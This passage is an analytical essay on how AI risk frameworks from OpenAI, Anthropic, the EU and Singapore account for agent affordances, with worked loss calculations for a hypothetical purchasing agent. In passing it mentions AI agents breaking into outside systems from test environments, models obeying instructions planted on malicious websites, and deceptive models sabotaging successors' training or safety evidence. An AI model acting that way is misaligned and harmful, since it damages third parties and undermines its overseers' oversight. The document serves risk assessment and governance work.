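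In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. In that time, the purchasing agent's script, which pays one invoice a second, could pay another 35 invoices.

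### Access as part of the threshold

Anthropic's policy also began with capabilities. Its first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its table of "capability or usage" thresholds includes one that depends partly on what a system can reach.

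That threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and deceptively. Together, these properties must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies. These systems might interfere with their successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

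The threshold requires all of its conditions to be met together, so it excludes a deceptive model with no access and a weak model with a great deal of access. Anthropic's recommended measures include limits on affordances, such as dividing up internal systems so that no AI model has too many opportunities for sabotage. However, the policy doesn't define how much access is "extensive", so two assessors could disagree about the same system. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons still depend only on what a model can do.

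An assessment that includes access can reach different conclusions about the same model in different settings. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers internal and external use separately and argues that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI adopted a more precise rule and decided what to stop partly by looking at affordances. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked the work case by case before letting it resume.

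OpenAI's new monitoring rule considers both a model's capability and its use of tools. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, it requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work covered, which gives the company a financial reason not to monitor everything. It plans to revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

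Meta's Rule of Two has a similar structure, because it requires supervision only when an agent has three properties at once. If a rule of this kind named the right combination, the purchasing agent's new payment account would trigger it. But the rule wouldn't reflect that memory makes the resulting loss four times as large, because a system either meets the rule or doesn't.

### Lists of affordances

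The European Union's AI Act imposes safety obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for complying with these obligations. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant to only a few providers.

In an appendix to that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's affordances alongside its capabilities and propensities as possible sources of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. Access to tools is on the list, so a provider has to consider it even when the tools work properly. This avoids the gap in *AgentDoG*, which counts tools as a source of risk only when something is wrong with them.

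A list can remind a provider to consider tools without indicating how much they matter. A model that can read a weather forecast and one that can operate a bank's payment system both have access to tools. The provider still has to estimate the risk and may use another method to do so.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company can consider affordances, as the Code asks, and then measure risk mainly with capability thresholds. The document publicly summarizes how OpenAI follows the Code's safety chapter, and serves as the company's framework under a Californian law. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. To estimate these risks, OpenAI sorts models into tiers, and the highest tier for cyberattacks again refers to what a "tool-augmented model" can do.

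Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework has a more detailed list. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by researchers at the government's technology agency and a Singaporean university, asks organisations to keep a register of risks. Every entry should have three parts:

- an element of the system, which may be a component such as memory, part of the design, or a capability such as running code
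- a failure, in which the agent goes wrong, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions
- a resulting hazard, such as a data breach or fraud

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* gives the example of a malicious website that injects instructions into an agent, which it classifies as external manipulation of the agent's internet access. The entry separates the attack from the affordance that exposes the agent to it, much as a fault tree separates a direct cause from an enabling condition. The paper's risk register links each risk to controls that could make the failure less likely or less damaging.

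The purchasing agent's payment account would be listed in the register under "business transactions", the framework's name for exchanging money or commitments with outsiders. But each entry starts from a single element, so the format doesn't show that a web-based fraud needs both internet access and the ability to pay. The same fraud could appear under internet access, business transactions and memory. This repetition does little harm when the firm uses the register to choose controls, and it may even help the firm see several ways to stop the fraud. But if the firm put a yearly loss beside each entry and added them up, it would count the same loss several times.

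### Adding points

The Singaporean framework comes close to counting affordances, although it doesn't award points. It argues that "systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier" and need stricter controls, particularly when those capabilities have a significant impact. It classes internet access, business transactions and code execution as capabilities, but memory as a component. An assessor who only counted the purchasing agent's capabilities would therefore get the same number with or without memory.

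A score that gives one point to each of the four affordances would at least include memory. The table compares that score with the losses already calculated for the agent.

| Affordances | Points | Expected yearly loss from unauthorised payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1 | $500 |
| Payment and web access | 2 | $1,000 |
| Payment and code execution | 2 | $1,500 |
| Payment and memory | 2 | $2,000 |
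| Web access, memory and code execution | 3 | $0 |
| Payment, web access and code execution | 3 | $3,000 |
| Payment, web access and memory | 3 | $4,000 |
| Payment, memory and code execution | 3 | $6,000 |
| All four | 4 | $12,000 |

An agent that scores three can have an expected loss of $6,000 or make no unauthorised payments. An agent that can only make payments scores one point but loses more money than an agent with the other three affordances.

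Better weights can't completely solve this. Suppose memory is worth w points. If the agent can't make payments, memory doesn't change the loss, so w would have to be zero for the score to match the loss. If the agent can make payments, memory quadruples the loss, so w would have to be greater than zero. No single value works in both cases, and the same is true of web access and code execution.

Addition works much better if the ability to pay decides whether the score applies at all. Among agents that can make payments, web access doubles the expected loss, memory multiplies it by four and code execution by three. If one point stands for a doubling, then web access is worth 1 point, memory 2 and code execution log₂ 3, or about 1.6. The expected loss is

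$500 × 2^(number of points),

and it is zero for any agent that can't pay. With all three affordances, the score is about 4.6 and the formula gives $12,000. The firm could round code execution up to 2 points to keep to whole numbers, which would overstate the loss by a third.

This version is almost as easy to use as the original, but it applies only to unauthorised payments. A leak of the supplier list would need its own score because it depends on a way to send data out, not on the ability to pay. The points also work only if memory and code execution have independent effects, as they do in this example.

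### The case for simple scores

Someone who oversees hundreds of agents may reasonably prefer a crude score to an elaborate model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* says organisations could assess every agent individually for a while, but calls this "unsustainable in the long run". It also describes some of the alternatives as highly complex, especially for developers without cybersecurity training. It argues for focusing on what an agent can do because people without technical knowledge can understand this approach.

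Simple scores are also easier to audit. An auditor can look up whether an agent has a payment account, but would need many test orders to confirm that the approval check misses only a tenth of wrong payments. A detailed model also gives assessors more numbers to adjust until they get the result they want.

Company frameworks can leave even more to judgement. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's policy demands, encourages and allows. Their "affordance analysis" concerns the affordances that the policy gives the company, not those of an AI system. They found that the policy asks for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and lets OpenAI's chief executive deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

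Fixed rules also have weaknesses, because people can design systems to score well on them. A team could replace a search tool, a payment tool and a messaging tool with one browser tool that does all three jobs. If the auditor counts tools, the score falls from three to one even though the agent can do just as much, so the auditor has to count the actions the tools allow.

How well a crude score works also depends on its purpose. The original, equal points are a fairly good way to decide which agents to examine first, but a poor way to decide which ones are safe. Suppose the firm gives a full assessment to every agent with at least three points. It would examine the four costliest combinations in the table, as well as one agent that can't make payments but is still worth examining because it could leak the supplier list. But if the firm automatically approved every agent with fewer than three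 points, it would accept an expected loss of $2,000 from an agent with payment and memory.

### Multiplying along a course of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is the fullest attempt to include affordances in a calculation. It offers developers, evaluators and regulators a workbook based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and criticises existing assessments for testing selectively and leaving important assumptions undocumented.

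The assessor first looks for hazards by examining aspects of the AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and its affordances. The assessor then traces how those aspects could lead to harm in the wider world, and how that harm could grow or spread. Next, the assessor estimates how likely and severe each outcome is, and records the evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

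An affordance can therefore help the assessor find a hazard and also form part of the pathway to harm. The assessor would think of planted instructions when looking at the purchasing agent's web access, and of fraud when looking at its payment account. Tracing the pathways would show that these are two parts of the same course of harm, so the assessor should merge them into one entry.

Once an affordance is in a pathway, the assessor can multiply by the probability that it is present. But Wisakanto and colleagues are cautious about borrowing traditional fault trees, because an AI system may fail in ways that no diagram includes. They also note that assessors can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. Affordances such as a payment account are easier to include.

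Because there is little history of AI disasters, the workbook uses broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Bands make it harder for assessors to overstate what they know, but they can hide the effect of an affordance. Suppose one band runs from $1,000 to $10,000 a year and the next from $10,000 to $100,000. Adding code execution to an agent with payment and memory triples its expected loss from $2,000 to $6,000, but the agent stays in the same band. Adding web access then only doubles the loss, to $12,000, but moves the agent up a band. An assessor who wants to compare affordances should therefore keep the estimates used to assign the bands.

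### Changes that require a new assessment

A framework can also treat a new affordance as a reason to reassess a model. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes its earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), allowing fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and adding significant new features. This is useful because the framework can apply even when the model itself hasn't changed.

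The EU Code also calls for providers to update their assessments when a model's affordances change materially, such as when it gains new tools. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its Frontier Governance Framework, it records foreseeable "conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The purchasing firm could similarly write that it accepts the agent's risk only while the bank limits payments to approved suppliers. If an administrator later removed that limit, it would be clear that the approval had lapsed.

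Anthropic's triggers depend more on the model. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. It also adds one within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Neither of these triggers includes new access by itself, although giving an internal model much more access might set off the second.

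If only "significant" changes trigger a reassessment, a series of smaller changes can go unassessed. Suppose the purchasing firm starts with an agent that can only make payments, and reassesses it whenever a change multiplies the expected loss by more than four. Adding the other three affordances one at a time would never trigger a reassessment, although together they multiply the loss by 24. The firm can avoid this by comparing the expected loss after each proposed change with the loss at the last full assessment, instead of with the loss just before the change.

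Even a well-designed trigger only determines when to reassess. If the new assessment measures only the model's capabilities, the result will be the same as before the payment account was connected.

### Who has the information

An AI model's developer usually knows much more about the model than its customers do, but the customers know more about the accounts, files and machines they connect to it. For the purchasing agent, the developer can best measure how often the model obeys planted instructions. Only the firm using the agent can find out how many untrusted pages it reads, whether it can make payments and how often the approval check fails.

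Neither the developer nor the customer can work out the $12,000 loss alone. The developer can act on a capability threshold without the customer's information, and the customer can act on a list of affordances without knowing much about the model. This division of knowledge probably explains much of the difference between company frameworks and Singapore's framework, which is meant for organisations that use agents.

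*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for advanced systems whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the other systems around them. Developers publish model cards and system cards that describe intended uses and limitations, though not all do so consistently. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

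OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require everyone involved to secure the systems they control. This would include model developers, the companies that host and run models, the organisations that offer them to users, and the users themselves. Giving responsibility for an affordance to whoever can withdraw it makes sense, but harm often crosses from one party's systems to another's. For example, before the break-ins from Irregular's test environment, Anthropic and Irregular could each have believed it was securing its own part.

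Someone therefore has to put the whole scenario together, and the firm that connects the affordances can usually see the most of it. To do this well, the firm needs the developer to provide a capability rating and data on how often the model obeys planted instructions or breaks rules when it has tools similar to the firm's, because having tools can change those rates. The developer could also state which affordances its safety tests assumed were absent.

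One objection is that such figures may not transfer to a firm's agent. A developer's test might use easier attacks than a real fraudster would, and the firm's instructions could change how the model behaves. The firm should treat the developer's rate as a starting estimate and test its own agent. Another objection is that small firms don't have anyone who can do these calculations. The developer or the seller of a payment tool could give them a simple score with the dangerous combinations already marked, so they would only have to enter the affordances they had connected.

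### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw a tool that proves dangerous. Once the company releases the weights, anyone can run the model with any tools they like. The company can't withdraw those affordances, and no customer can vouch for how others will use the model. OpenAI would reassess a model before releasing its weights, and says its tests should reflect the access that people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

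A developer could try to estimate the mix of affordances that people will connect. Suppose 1,000 firms download the purchasing agent's model and use it to make payments, with the same losses as in the original example. If 950 of them add only web access and 50 add web access, memory and code execution, their expected losses come to

950 × $1,000 + 50 × $12,000 = $1.55 million a year.

The 50 firms account for 39 per cent of the total. If another 100 firms later add memory and code execution, the total rises to $2.65 million, and the developer may never find out. Assuming from the start that every firm would connect everything gives $12 million, nearly eight times the original estimate. For ordinary financial losses, the developer would do better to survey its users than to assume the worst.

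The worst case deserves more weight when one deployment could cause a catastrophe. If each of 1,000 users independently has a one in 1,000 chance of connecting the last tools needed for a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A developer deciding whether to release such a model should therefore assume that someone will connect the tools. OpenAI makes the same assumption in its capability thresholds.
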